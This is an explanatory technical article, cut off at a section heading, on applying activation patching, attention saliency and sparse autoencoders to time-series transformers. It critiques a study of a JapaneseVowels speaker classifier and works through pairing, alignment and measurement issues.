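# Activation patching, attention saliency and sparse autoencoders in time-series transformers

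## How transformers read time series, and how that differs from reading text

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a heartbeat trace or the hourly load on a power grid. Transformers, the neural-network architecture behind large language models, now classify and forecast such series, and their internal workings are as hard to follow there as they are with text. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's output through its internal parts, developed activation patching, attention saliency and sparse autoencoders largely on language models. Since 2025, a few groups have applied these methods to time series. Earlier explanation methods for time-series models mostly focused on the input. According to *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment* (2026), a large body of work scores variables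 or timesteps by their influence on a prediction. In the newer studies, researchers look for the layers, attention heads and internal directions that turn those inputs into an output.

### Two tasks

In classification, a model assigns a whole series to one of a fixed set of classes. In the small JapaneseVowels benchmark, for example, the task is to identify which of nine speakers is pronouncing Japanese vowels. Each recording is a sequence of short audio frames with 12 numbers per frame. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-based Time Series Classification*, Kalnāre, Kitharidis and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer for this task at Leiden University, with 270 recordings for training and 370 for testing. They cut or zero-padded every recording to 25 frames. The classifier outputs nine probabilities that sum to one.

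In forecasting, the output is a continuation of the series. For example, in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) trained a model called PatchTST on the Traffic benchmark, which holds hourly readings from 862 road sensors. PatchTST takes the last 336 hours (two weeks) from a sensor and predicts the next 96 (four days), with one number per hour, and they scored these predictions by mean squared error. Other models output a probability distribution over the future, or sample several possible futures. Researchers often score these with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole predicted distribution with the value that occurred; lower is better.

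### One recording through the Leiden classifier

The input is a grid of 25 frames by 12 numbers. The first step, the embedding, turns each frame into a longer vector called a token, the unit a transformer processes. The Leiden classifier builds its tokens with three small convolutions, which compute weighted sums of neighbouring frames at each point along the series. It then adds a learned vector for each position, because attention alone does not account for the order of the tokens.

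Next comes attention, the only part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each attention head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked as the rows of *Q*, *K* and *V*, the head computes

softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*,

where *d* is the length of a key. The product *QK*ᵀ holds one score for every pair of tokens, and the softmax turns each row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head's output at a token is the average of all the values under that token's weights. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, contrast this with classical autoregression, where each past step keeps one fixed coefficient for every input. Attention weights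 change with each new series even though the trained matrices stay the same. The Leiden classifier has eight heads in each of three layers, so a single recording produces 24 tables of 25 by 25 weights.

The layer mixes the outputs of its eight heads and adds the result to the vectors it started from. A feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms each token separately, with a nonlinear function between two matrix multiplications, and the layer adds that result too. Leaving normalisation aside, one layer is

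*x* ← *x* + attention(*x*), then *x* ← *x* + FFN(*x*).

The running sum *x* is called the residual stream. An activation is any vector the model computes along the way, such as a head's output, an FFN's output or the residual stream. All the methods in this field record or change activations.

The model ends with an output head, which is unrelated to attention heads. The Leiden classifier takes the largest value of each coordinate across the 25 positions, maps the resulting vector to nine scores, and applies a softmax. PatchTST instead concatenates its final token vectors and multiplies the result by one matrix to get the 96 forecast values.

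### Four kinds of token

The same machinery works for text and numbers, but the inputs differ. A language model's tokenizer splits text into words and pieces of words, so "Forecasting" might become "Fore", "cast" and "ing". A series of real numbers has no standard unit, as Chen and Wang point out, and designers have settled on four.

The oldest way to tokenize a time series is to use one token per time step, as the Leiden classifier does. Long inputs then take a lot of computation, because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the number of tokens. An input of 336 hourly steps needs 112,896 scores per head. Early forecasters that used time-step tokens were also less accurate than DLinear, a one-layer linear model, as Kim and Kim (2026) recount in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*.

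PatchTST makes each token from 16 consecutive points and starts a new token every 8 points. These are called patch tokens, a term unrelated to activation patching. This reduces the 336 hours to 42 tokens and the number of attention scores to 1,764. On the Traffic dataset, Nie and colleagues report that training time fell from 10,040 seconds to 464, and the squared error from 0.397 to 0.367. PatchTST also processes each variable separately with the same weights, so the 862 sensors are 862 separate inputs and no information passes between them.

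Chronos (Ansari, Stella et al., 2024), from Amazon, treats a time series most like text. It divides each value by the average absolute value of the series so far, then rounds it to one of a fixed set of evenly spaced bins between −15 and 15. If a series averages 200, a reading of 300 becomes 1.5 and gets the token for the bin around 1.5. The vocabulary has 4,096 entries, two of which mark padding and the end of a sequence, so each bin is a little over 0.007 wide. The tokens go into T5, an existing language-model architecture with an encoder that processes the past and a decoder that produces the future one token at a time. At each step, the decoder outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, as a language model does.

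iTransformer goes the other way. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *iTransformer*, turn the entire history of one variable into a single token. Attention then runs across variables and not across time, and the order of events survives only inside each token's vector. The model needs no position embedding.

A finding about "position 7" therefore depends heavily on the model. Counting from zero:

| Token | Model | What position 7 holds |
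|---|---|---|
| Time step | Leiden classifier | The eighth audio frame, all 12 numbers together |
| Run of points | PatchTST | Points 56 to 71 of one variable |
| Quantised value | Chronos-T5 | The eighth value, rounded, relative to the average size of its series |
| Whole variable | iTransformer | The full history of the eighth variable, and no particular moment |

These descriptions are simplified. The convolutions in the Leiden classifier span 5, 3 and 3 frames, which together cover nine, so its position 7 already combines frames 3 to 11 before any attention. In PatchTST, each run overlaps the next by half. Points 56 to 63 are also in position 6 and points 64 to 71 are also in position 8, so overwriting position 7 leaves a copy of all its points in those two positions. After the first attention layer, a position in any of these models can hold information from every position it can attend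 to.

### Foundation models

Nie and colleagues trained PatchTST on the kind of data it would forecast, as nearly everyone did until recently. A time-series foundation model is instead pretrained on a large and varied collection of series, so that others can use it on new series without retraining (zero-shot forecasting). The best known are Chronos, TimesFM, MOMENT and Moirai. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) puts their size at tens to hundreds of millions of parameters, which is small next to language models. Ansari and colleagues trained Chronos on about 890,000 series with about 84 billion observations. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, lower scores are better and repeating the last season scores 1. As of July 2026, Chen and Wang list Chronos-2 at 0.485 and TimesFM-2.5 at 0.490, against 0.816 for the best of their statistical and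 task-trained baselines. Laglil and colleagues found that further training on the target data still improves accuracy. Interpretability work does not always use the newest release. *Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026), for example, examines Chronos-T5-Large, the 710-million-parameter model from 2024.

These models appeal to interpretability researchers because one set of weights handles many kinds of series. A mechanism found in Chronos could therefore be general, whereas one found in the Leiden classifier may be a quirk of its nine speakers and 270 recordings.

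### Observing and intervening

Some methods only record what happens inside a model during a normal run, while others change something inside it and measure the effect on the output. A recording can show that information is present, or that an attention head gives a token a large weight, without showing that the output depends on it. In attention, a token contributes its weight times its value vector, so a token with a large weight contributes almost nothing if its value vector is near zero. Kim and Kim make a similar point about probing, in which researchers train a simple predictor to read some property from the activations. If the predictor succeeds, the property is readable there, but the model may not use it.

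Activation patching is an intervention used to find the components of a model that carry the difference between two inputs. Researchers run the model on both inputs, copy an internal activation from one run into the other, and measure how much the output changes. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) recounts that language-model researchers have used it to locate factual associations and to trace circuits, the groups of components that together perform a task. Ablation is a coarser intervention that removes a component's contribution altogether.

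Attention saliency is the average attention that each token receives in a head. Researchers use it to see where in the series the head draws its information from, without intervening on the model. By 2019, language researchers commonly read attention weights as explanations, though the practice was disputed. Kalnāre and colleagues use the scores to choose which timesteps to test by intervention.

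A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train on a model's recorded activations to identify the separate patterns a layer combines in one vector. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) traces the method to work on language models by Bricken and colleagues in 2023, which Templeton and colleagues scaled up to production models a year later. Finding features is observational, but researchers can also intervene by editing a feature and running the rest of the model on the edited activation, as Mishra did in Chronos.

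### What the methods lose without text

The first difference is that a person cannot read time-series tokens the way they read words. If a feature in a language model is active on the names of bridges, a researcher can see this by listing the words. A token in Chronos means something like "1.5 times the usual size", and a patch token is a short stretch of the series. Nie and colleagues note that a single time step lacks the kind of meaning a word has, and Kalnāre and colleagues list the same problem as a limitation of their study. Unlike words, numbers have order and distance. *A Theoretical Analysis of Detecting Large Model-Generated Time Series* (2025) gives the example that token 490 is closer to 500 than to 560, so every token has neighbours with similar meanings. This helps a model learn, but a researcher still cannot tell from it whether a feature represents a peak, a rising trend or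 a loud consonant. Inspecting the examples that activate a feature most strongly is established practice for language models but, according to *TSAE* (2026), still underexplored for time series.

Time series also lack the closely matched pairs of inputs that activation patching relies on heavily. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Only the landmark changes, so an activation that moves the answer from Rome towards Paris must have to do with the landmark, not the grammar or the fact that the answer is a city. In contrast, two recordings of the same speaker can differ in all 300 of their values. Kalnāre and colleagues paired a recording that their model classified correctly with one from the same speaker that it misclassified. This is sensible, but a copied activation then carries every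 difference between the two recordings at once.

Building a pair by hand, such as a series with and without a single spike, is cleaner, but an edit at one time step can still change tokens across the whole input. Chronos, for example, divides each series by the average size of its values. If one value out of 512 rises from 1 to 10 times that average, the average rises by nearly 2%, and a reading elsewhere with a scaled value of 1.5 drops by three or four bins. PatchTST and iTransformer also normalise each series before processing it, so the same problem arises there.

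Finally, the effect of an intervention is harder to measure in most forecasters than in text models or classifiers. In the Colosseum example, a researcher only needs to compare the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris". For classifiers, Kalnāre and colleagues report ΔP, the change in the probability of the true class. PatchTST outputs no probabilities, and an intervention may improve some of its 96 values while making others worse. Chronos does output probabilities, but the probability of the correct bin is a poor measure because a forecast one bin away is nearly perfect and still counts as a miss. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that their training loss has the same defect. Mishra instead measures the change in CRPS over a 64-step forecast. This is reasonable, but CRPS is in the units of the data, so changes in it can't be compared directly across datasets as changes in probability can.

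## How activation patching is carried out on time series

Activation patching needs one trained model and two inputs, and the model's weights stay fixed throughout. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the procedure for text, and it carries over to time series almost unchanged:

1. Run the model on an input it handles well, and save the activations of interest. This is the clean run.
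2. Run the model on a second input, one it handles badly, and record the output. This is the corrupted run.
3. Run the model on the second input again. When the computation reaches the chosen component, overwrite its output with the saved one, then let all later steps run as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the output of the corrupted run.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other component.

The input that supplies the activation is the donor, and the input that receives it is the recipient.

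Kalnāre and colleagues used only pairs in which the true class had a probability above 0.95 in the clean run and below 0.50 in the corrupted run. They copied activations at three scales: all eight heads of a layer, one head at all 25 positions, and one head at a single position. A full sweep of their three-layer classifier therefore takes 3 + 24 + 600 = 627 patched runs per pair, which requires little compute for a model of that size.

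Kim and Kim overwrite the output of attention or the FFN with its clean value before the layer adds it to the residual stream. This location matters because overwriting the stream just after attention would give the FFN clean input, and it would then produce its clean output. The layer would end in the same state as if the stream had been overwritten after the FFN, so the two components would get identical scores. In some experiments, Kim and Kim also ran two sanity checks, one with the copying switched off and one that copied clean activations into the clean run itself. Neither changed the output, as expected.

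### Denoising and noising

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising. In noising, the researcher instead copies a corrupted activation into a clean run and checks whether the model still gives the right answer.

Denoising tests sufficiency, meaning whether restoring one component's clean output recovers the right answer while the rest of the input stays corrupted. Noising tests necessity, meaning whether corrupting one component breaks the answer when everything else starts out clean. If it does, the model depended on that component and nothing else compensated for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show why neither result implies the other.

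Suppose that head A detects a rise early in a series, head B detects a dip near the end, and a later unit responds only when both are present. This is an AND arrangement. Now suppose instead that A and B both detect the same peak and the later unit responds to either of them, an OR arrangement. Testing A alone gives:

| Arrangement | Denoising: restore A in the corrupted run | Noising: corrupt A in the clean run |
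|---|---|---|
| A and B both needed | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B enough | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

A denoising sweep thus misses both heads of an AND, and a noising sweep misses both heads of an OR. Transformers contain both arrangements. A later head may depend on an earlier one (AND), and language models have backup heads that take over when another head fails (OR). Heimersheim and Nanda cite one estimate that backups restore about 70% of the lost effect, so noising the original head often still has a visible but reduced effect.

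A component can also be "sufficient" without producing the result on its own. In the clean run, a late component receives clean input, so its saved output includes the effects of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head followed by one neuron. Restoring the neuron is enough to bring back "Prize", although the neuron could not have produced it without the head. For the same reason, Kim and Kim's measurements are biased towards the FFN, which comes after attention in each layer.

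Kalnāre et al. and Kim and Kim both use denoising, so their patching tests whether a component is sufficient. The classifier may still need a head that has a small score. In a separate experiment, Kim and Kim zero whole components to see what a trained model relies on.

### Making the pair

A patching result is about the difference between the two inputs, so it can only be as specific as that difference. Researchers have made pairs in several ways:

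| Pair | What stays fixed | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence with one word or name swapped | Length, grammar, all other words | One fact, and the answer |
| A sentence with noise added to one name | All other words | The name becomes unreadable |
| Two recordings of the same class | The true class | Possibly every value |
| One series with its segments shuffled | All values, and their order within a segment | The order of the segments |
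| Histories generated by opposite rules | The latest steps, the long-run mean and variance | The rule, and all earlier values |
| A series with and without one event | Everything else in the input | One event |

Two ways of corrupting the input come from language research. One swaps a name for another with the same number of tokens, and the other adds random noise to the name's embedding, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. Zhang and Nanda prefer the swap because both sentences are then ordinary text, whereas noise may put the early layers into states that don't occur in normal use. In GPT-2 XL, an older language model, noise made recall of facts seem concentrated in the feed-forward layers around layer 16, with a peak patching effect two to five times as high as with swaps. If the choice of corruption matters this much in text, a map of important layers in a time-series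 model also needs checking with a second corruption method.

Two recordings of the same class can still differ in loudness, timing or length, and any of these could be why the model misclassified one of them. Kalnāre and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, because the recordings in each pair share a class, the differences mostly reflect how the model decides. Their design has the advantage of using real recordings for both inputs, so neither run exposes the model to an unfamiliar kind of data. They used two pairs. Averaging over many pairs would reduce the effect of accidental differences, and *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, describes sweeps over many pairs as normal research practice.

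Kim and Kim make the corrupted input from the clean one by cutting PatchTST's input into 21 segments of 16 steps and randomly shuffling them. This keeps every value, and therefore the mean and variance, which avoids the normalisation problem of hand-made edits. But PatchTST's tokens overlap, so about half of them hold an intact segment in the wrong place, and nearly all the others span a join between two segments that were not originally adjacent, often with a sudden jump in the middle. The corrupted run therefore differs from the clean one both in the order of events and in these artificial jumps. For iTransformer, which has one token per variable, Kim and Kim also shifted each variable in time by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the start. This keeps each variable's values but destroys the timing between variables. It also misaligns each variable with its own future, which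 makes the resulting errors harder to interpret.

The most controlled pairs are synthetic. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models*, generate series from a rule that they know, such as

*x*ₜ = *s* · 0.3 · *x*ₜ₋₁ + noise,

where *s* is either +1 or −1. If the last value is 2, the best forecast of the next one is 0.6 under the positive rule and −0.6 under the negative rule. For each test series they fix the last 96 steps and generate two earlier histories that lead up to them, one under each rule. They also choose the 96 steps so that these give little away about which rule is at work. A model can then only tell the rules apart from the older history. This comes close to swapping one word, with one flaw: the two histories are separate random draws, so they differ in all their accidents as well as in the rule. Dai and colleagues reduce this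 by averaging over four donors.

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) change even less of the input in *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*. In their synthetic data, a spike in one series is followed by a response in another a fixed number of steps later, and the history contains nine examples of this. They compare two inputs that differ only in whether one last spike is present. Apart from the effects of any rescaling the spike causes, any difference between the two runs must come from the spike itself. Both designs sacrifice realism, since a component that handles an artificial spike may play little part in forecasting electricity demand.

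### The alignment problem

Patching copies an activation from, say, position 12 of the donor into position 12 of the recipient. This is harmless when the inputs are two sentences that differ by a swapped word, because position 12 has the same role in both. Two recordings may not line up this way. One speaker may be in the middle of a vowel at timestep 12 while another has nearly finished. Cutting or padding every recording to 25 frames gives them the same length but doesn't align their content. If a donor had only 15 frames, its activation at position 21 would be computed from padding, and copying it would test the effect of silence.

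Timing differences between the donor and recipient matter most for claims about single timesteps. A large effect at position 21 shows that this donor's activation there holds something useful for this recipient. It doesn't show that the model relies on the twenty-second frame of recordings in general, or on a particular moment in the vowel. Copying a head's outputs at all 25 positions is safer because it keeps them in order relative to each other, but they are still combined with the outputs of seven other heads that follow the recipient's timing.

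A researcher could check whether the exact moment matters by aligning the two recordings before patching, using dynamic time warping, a standard technique that stretches and compresses one series to match another. A simpler check is to write the donor's activation for position 12 into positions 10, 11, 13 and 14 as well, one at a time. If the effect barely changes, the exact moment is unimportant. This is quite likely in the Leiden classifier, whose output head keeps only the largest values and discards their positions.

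Shuffling a single series mostly avoids the problem, because the clean activation for position 12 comes from the same series and describes the stretch that belongs there. However, the surrounding positions are still shuffled, and the clean and shuffled runs differ more with each layer. Kim and Kim therefore base their main conclusions on the first layer.

### The donor problem

Suppose the classifier mistakes a recording of speaker 2 for speaker 3, and the error is corrected by copying in one attention head's activation from a recording of speaker 2 that it classifies correctly and with confidence. The head may have failed on the recipient, in which case the donor supplied the result it should have computed. Alternatively, the donor's activation may contain strong evidence for speaker 2, which would push any recording towards that class, whatever caused the error. Both would raise the probability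 of the true class. The second explanation is especially plausible for the Leiden classifier because, with its output head, strong evidence at one copied position can outweigh the recipient's evidence at the other 24.

The same ambiguity arises in research on language models. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) tests whether a transplanted activation makes a model copy the donor's answer or work out a new answer from the donor's value and the recipient's other information. With standard donors, both routes lead to the same answer, so although the model "follows the donor" in 316 to 380 of 512 cases per run, these results don't show which route it took. The paper resolves the ambiguity by using donors for which the two routes give different answers. In 1,994 such cases, the main models copied the donor's answer 12 times and gave the newly computed one 1,969 times.

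*Auditing CoT Answer-Hijack Patches* (2026) reports puzzle experiments in which activations from a problem's own clean run restored the right answer in 60% of 30 cases, while activations from other problems' clean runs restored it in 43%. In a similar set of 31 cases, using activations from the same donor run for every problem restored the right answer in 55%, compared with 16% when the activations were replaced with zeros. The samples are small, so these percentages are rough, but much of the recovery evidently did not depend on information about the problem being patched.

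Kalnāre and colleagues only paired recordings of the same class, so their experiments can't separate repair from imported evidence, but donors from other classes could. One test would copy the same head from a confident recording of speaker 5 into the misclassified recording of speaker 2. If the head carries evidence about who is speaking, the probability of speaker 5 should go up. If it performs a step that every speaker needs, such as finding where the vowel begins, the donor should help the model recognise speaker 2. It would be just as useful to copy the head from speaker 2 into a recording of speaker 5 that the model already gets right. That recording has no error to repair, so a rise in speaker 2's probability would point to imported evidence. Both tests require recording all nine probabilities instead of only the true speaker's.

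It also helps to know what effect copying arbitrary activations would have. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two such baselines in a language model: a donor that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, and an equal number of random heads outside the suspected circuit. The result counts as evidence for the circuit only if the matched donor outperforms both. Among time-series studies, Dai and colleagues have the most thorough controls, using opposite-rule, shuffled and random donors in TimesFM.

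### Measuring the output

For a classifier, Kalnāre and colleagues use

ΔP = *P*(true class, patched run) − *P*(true class, corrupted run).

The largest possible ΔP depends on the recipient's starting probability. It was 0.893 for their main recipient, which began at 0.107, but would be only 0.6 for one that began at 0.4. Probabilities also change unevenly with the scores they are computed from. With two classes, raising the log-odds of the true class (the difference between the two scores) from −5 to −3 adds 4 percentage points to its probability, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46. Two heads that contribute equally can therefore have very different values of ΔP. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using the score difference for this reason. In the Leiden classifier, that would be the score of the true speaker minus the score of the wrongly predicted speaker.

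The score difference also has a weakness. A copy that merely damages the model tends to even out all the scores, which lowers the wrong answer's score and so looks like progress. ΔP is less prone to this error. If a copy damaged the Leiden classifier so badly that all nine speakers became equally likely, the true speaker's probability would be 0.111, a ΔP of only 0.004. Both measures are easy to report, and a disagreement between them is informative.

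For forecasts, Kim and Kim measure the error recovered:

error recovered = MSE(corrupted run) − MSE(patched run),

where MSE is the mean squared error. The result depends on how much harm the corruption did in the first place, which they call the damage: the corrupted run's MSE minus the clean run's. Normalised recovery divides one by the other. For any measure *M*, it is

(*M*(patched) − *M*(corrupted)) / (*M*(clean) − *M*(corrupted)).

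The effect of a patch can be normalised by dividing the error it removes by the error that the corruption added. A value of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Zhang and Nanda normalise score differences this way, and *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same formula to language models that count letters. Normalising can change the conclusion drawn from a comparison. On two benchmarks of electricity-transformer data, restoring first-layer attention lowers the MSE by 0.229 on ETTm1 and 0.022 on ETTm2, a tenfold difference. However, the corruption had raised the MSE by 1.129 and 0.100 respectively, so the recovered shares are similar, at 20% and 22%. The ratio becomes erratic when the added error is close to zero, and it can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

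A lower error doesn't guarantee that the model has gone back to its clean behaviour. A copy could flatten a wild forecast into a straight line, which is often closer to the truth than a wild forecast, without restoring anything. Measuring the distance between the patched forecast and the clean forecast would expose this. When researchers know what the response should look like, they can also test for its shape. Choi and colleagues subtract the forecast without the event from the forecast with it, average the result *D* over many windows, and compare it with the true response *Q*:

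gain = ⟨*D*, *Q*⟩ / ⟨*Q*, *Q*⟩,

where the brackets mean multiplying the two step by step and adding up. If the true response is 1, 2, 1 and the forecasts differ by 0.5, 1, 0.5, the gain is 3/6 = 0.5. A response in the wrong direction gives a negative number. The measure would work equally well on patched runs.

### Two heads by hand

Researchers usually test components one at a time, and it is tempting to add up the results. An invented example shows how this goes wrong. A classifier has two classes. Heads A and B sit in the same layer, and each writes a single number: 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A neuron in the FFN after them computes max(0, A + B − 1), so it is active only if both heads are. The log-odds of the true class are

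−3 + A + B + 4 × neuron.

| Restored | Neuron | Log-odds | P(true class) | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −3 | 0.047 | – |
| A | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| B | 0 | −2 | 0.119 | 0.072 |
| A and B | 1 | 3 | 0.953 | 0.905 |

The separate effects add up to 0.144, less than a sixth of the joint effect. Noising instead overstates the separate effects. Corrupting either head in the clean run lowers the probability from 0.953 to 0.119, a loss of 0.833, so each head seems responsible for nearly all of the joint effect. If the heads were interchangeable, with log-odds of −3 + 4 × max(A, B), restoring either one would give a ΔP of 0.684. The two effects would then add up to 1.367, although a probability can change by at most 1.

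Not every such gap means that the heads interact. Take the neuron away, so that the log-odds are just −3 + A + B. Restoring both heads now gives a probability of 0.269 and a ΔP of 0.222, still well above 0.144, although the heads contribute entirely independently. The excess comes from the curve that turns scores into probabilities. The way to tell the two cases apart is to combine all four runs on the log-odds scale:

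*T* = both − A only − B only + neither.

*T* is 3 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 4 with the neuron, which equals the neuron's weight, and −1 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 0 without it. Kalnāre and colleagues found that the effects of one head's timesteps do not sum to the effect of the whole head, and they attribute this to interactions inside the network. Because they measured the effects in ΔP, some of the gap could come from the softmax alone.

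*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* extends this four-run contrast to the harder case in which A feeds B. Restoring A then also changes B, so the "A only" run must restore A while holding B at its old output. The paper also proves that single-component tests can't, in general, reveal such interactions. If the components feed each other linearly and the result is a polynomial of up to third degree in their outputs, testing them one at a time leaves 30% of the dimensions of the space of possible polynomials undetermined with two components, and 71% with five.

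Interactions can also be small. For pairs of heads in GPT-2 small that help complete sentences with the right name, the typical contrast was 2.6% of the later head's own effect, although it was much larger in individual cases. This figure was measured with the later head's output held fixed, so it excludes any influence the earlier head has on that output.

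## Layers, heads and timesteps in a speech classifier

Kalnāre and colleagues patched every layer, head and timestep of the Leiden classifier's attention, one misclassified recording at a time, and combined the results into a graph of how information flows from the input to the prediction. Their November 2025 paper covers two pairs of recordings. The bachelor's thesis behind it, *Adaptation of Mechanistic Interpretability Methods to Time Series Transformers in Classification Tasks* (Kalnare, 2025), adds a third pair.

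### The recordings and the errors

According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Japanese Vowels* page, nine male speakers said the vowels "a" and "e" in succession, and each recording has 7 to 29 frames. A frame covers 25.6 milliseconds of sound and a new one starts every 6.4 milliseconds, so the longest recording lasts about a fifth of a second. Each frame has 12 channels, which are numbers that summarise the shape of the sound's spectrum. Each speaker has 30 training recordings and between 24 and 88 test recordings.

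Kalnāre and colleagues trained the three-layer, eight-head model for 100 passes through the 270 training recordings, in batches of four. It identified the right speaker in 97.57% of the 370 test recordings, making nine errors.

Denoising requires recordings that the model misclassifies, and there are only nine, whereas noising could have started from any of the 361 that it classified correctly. Kalnāre and colleagues argue that the model's high accuracy ensures that patching effects reflect learned structure rather than noise. That is reasonable for the model as a whole, but the recipients come from the 2.4% of recordings that it misclassifies.

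In the main pair, both recordings are of speaker 2. The model classifies the donor correctly with a probability that rounds to 100%, but it misclassifies the recipient as speaker 3 and gives speaker 2 a probability of only 10.7%.

### Layers and heads in the main pair

Kalnāre and colleagues number everything from zero, so layer 0 is the first. Copying the outputs of all eight heads in layer 0 raised the probability of speaker 2 by 0.89, compared with 0.87 for layer 1 and 0.82 for layer 2. They conclude that the earliest attention block carries the most critical signal.

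Layer 0 ranks first, but ΔP is a poor measure of its lead because the largest possible value for this recipient was 0.893. The probability left for the eight wrong speakers is more informative. It was under 1% after copying layer 0, about 2% after layer 1 and about 7% after layer 2, so the lead looks larger than the raw scores suggest.

The three effects add up to 2.58, almost three times the possible maximum, so they can't be separate contributions. Layer 2's clean output already includes the effects of earlier layers, and copying activations into layer 0 changes what every later layer computes. Patching any of the three layers can evidently introduce the donor's answer, whether the copied activations repair a failed step or just add evidence for speaker 2.

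The differences between layers are much larger for single heads. Head 6 in layer 0 had the biggest effect, raising the probability of speaker 2 by 0.68 to 0.787. Most heads in layers 1 and 2 added less than 0.20. According to the paper's text, heads 0, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in layer 0 each raised the probability above 0.78, but its heatmap shows this only for head 6. The more careful wording in the thesis is that each of the five heads was enough to restore the correct class.

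In Kalnāre and colleagues' results, 15 of the 24 heads raised the probability by at least 0.10, including all eight in layer 0. The effect therefore seems more spread out than in the sparse circuit they describe, where a handful of heads account for most of it. If any one of five heads can repair the error, the heads probably carry overlapping evidence, as in the OR arrangement, and a noising sweep could miss them all.

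### Single timesteps and combinations

Copying head 6's output at one timestep at a time had small effects. Timesteps 1, 16, 21 and 23 had the largest, each adding between 0.05 and 0.064 to the probability. About half of the 25 timesteps added less than 0.01, and timesteps 6 and 8 slightly lowered it. The single-timestep effects sum to 0.43, whereas copying the head's whole output added 0.68.

Kalnāre and colleagues also ranked all 600 combinations of layer, head and timestep, and copied the best ones together. The best five raised the probability of speaker 2 from 0.107 to 0.540. Adding the sixth lowered it to 0.478, although copying the sixth alone had helped. With ten combinations the probability reached 0.745, still lower than when they copied head 6 alone at every timestep.

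The effects of the five best sites are not simply additive, even though their individual effects sum to 0.421, very close to their joint effect of 0.432. The table compares each site's effect alone with what it added on top of the sites above it, both in probability and in log-odds, ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)), calculated from the published probabilities.

| Site | ΔP alone | ΔP when added | Log-odds alone | Log-odds when added |
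|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 7, timestep 21 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Layer 1, head 7, timestep 21 | 0.087 | 0.045 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Layer 2, head 7, timestep 22 | 0.081 | 0.034 | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Layer 0, head 6, timestep 16 | 0.064 | 0.100 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Layer 0, head 3, timestep 17 | 0.062 | 0.127 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

The sites in layers 1 and 2 lost most of their effect once the layer 0 site was patched. They probably carry much of the same evidence, perhaps passed up from layer 0. The last two sites appeared to add more probability when patched with the others than when patched alone, but they added slightly less on the log-odds scale, so their apparent synergy comes from the softmax. The drop at the sixth site appears on both scales, so some real interference took place there.

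Three of the five sites belong to a head numbered 7, the last in its layer. Kalnare suggests that the final head in each layer may play a particularly significant role, but the shared number is probably a coincidence, because heads in different layers share no weights and the numbering within a layer is arbitrary.

Kalnāre and colleagues chose the best five of 600 sites using one pair of recordings, then tested them on the same pair. Testing five random sites would give a baseline, and testing the same five sites in another misclassified recording of speaker 2 would show whether the choice generalises.

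### The causal graph

Kalnāre and colleagues combine these results in a graph with three tiers of nodes: the 25 timesteps, the 24 heads and the classes. The weight of an arrow from a timestep to a head is the ΔP from copying that head's output at that timestep. Another arrow leads from the head to the true class.

The diagram has two versions. One contains only the five best sites, and both arrows for each site have the same weight. The other uses thresholds. A head has an arrow to the class if copying the whole head raises the probability by at least 0.10, and an arrow from each timestep where copying the head's output adds at least 0.01. In this version, timesteps 21 to 24 have the most outgoing arrows, with another peak at timestep 1. Eight of the ten heads with the most incoming arrows are in layer 0.

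The experiments behind the drawing tested only single sites, even though it looks like a circuit diagram. For an arrow from timestep 21 to a head, Kalnāre and colleagues copied the head's output at that timestep, although the arrow suggests that the head reads the input there. That output is an average of values from every position the head attends to, so even in layer 0 it can contain information from the start of the recording.

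The graph also has no arrows between heads. Any effect of layer 0 must reach the answer through the heads and FFNs of later layers or through the residual stream that bypasses them, and the graph does not distinguish these routes. One could test a route by copying in the clean output of head 7 in layer 0 at timestep 21 while holding head 7 in layer 1 at its corrupted output. If much of the +0.127 disappears, that part of the effect passed through the layer 1 head. Kalnare mentions this kind of tracing as an extension used in language models, but the arrows in the graph come from the simpler test.

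The arrow counts also do not provide separate evidence that layer 0 matters most. All eight heads in layer 0 passed the 0.10 threshold, compared with five in layer 1 and two in layer 2. The count of incoming arrows is then based on another set of ΔP values from the same pair of recordings.

### The other pairs

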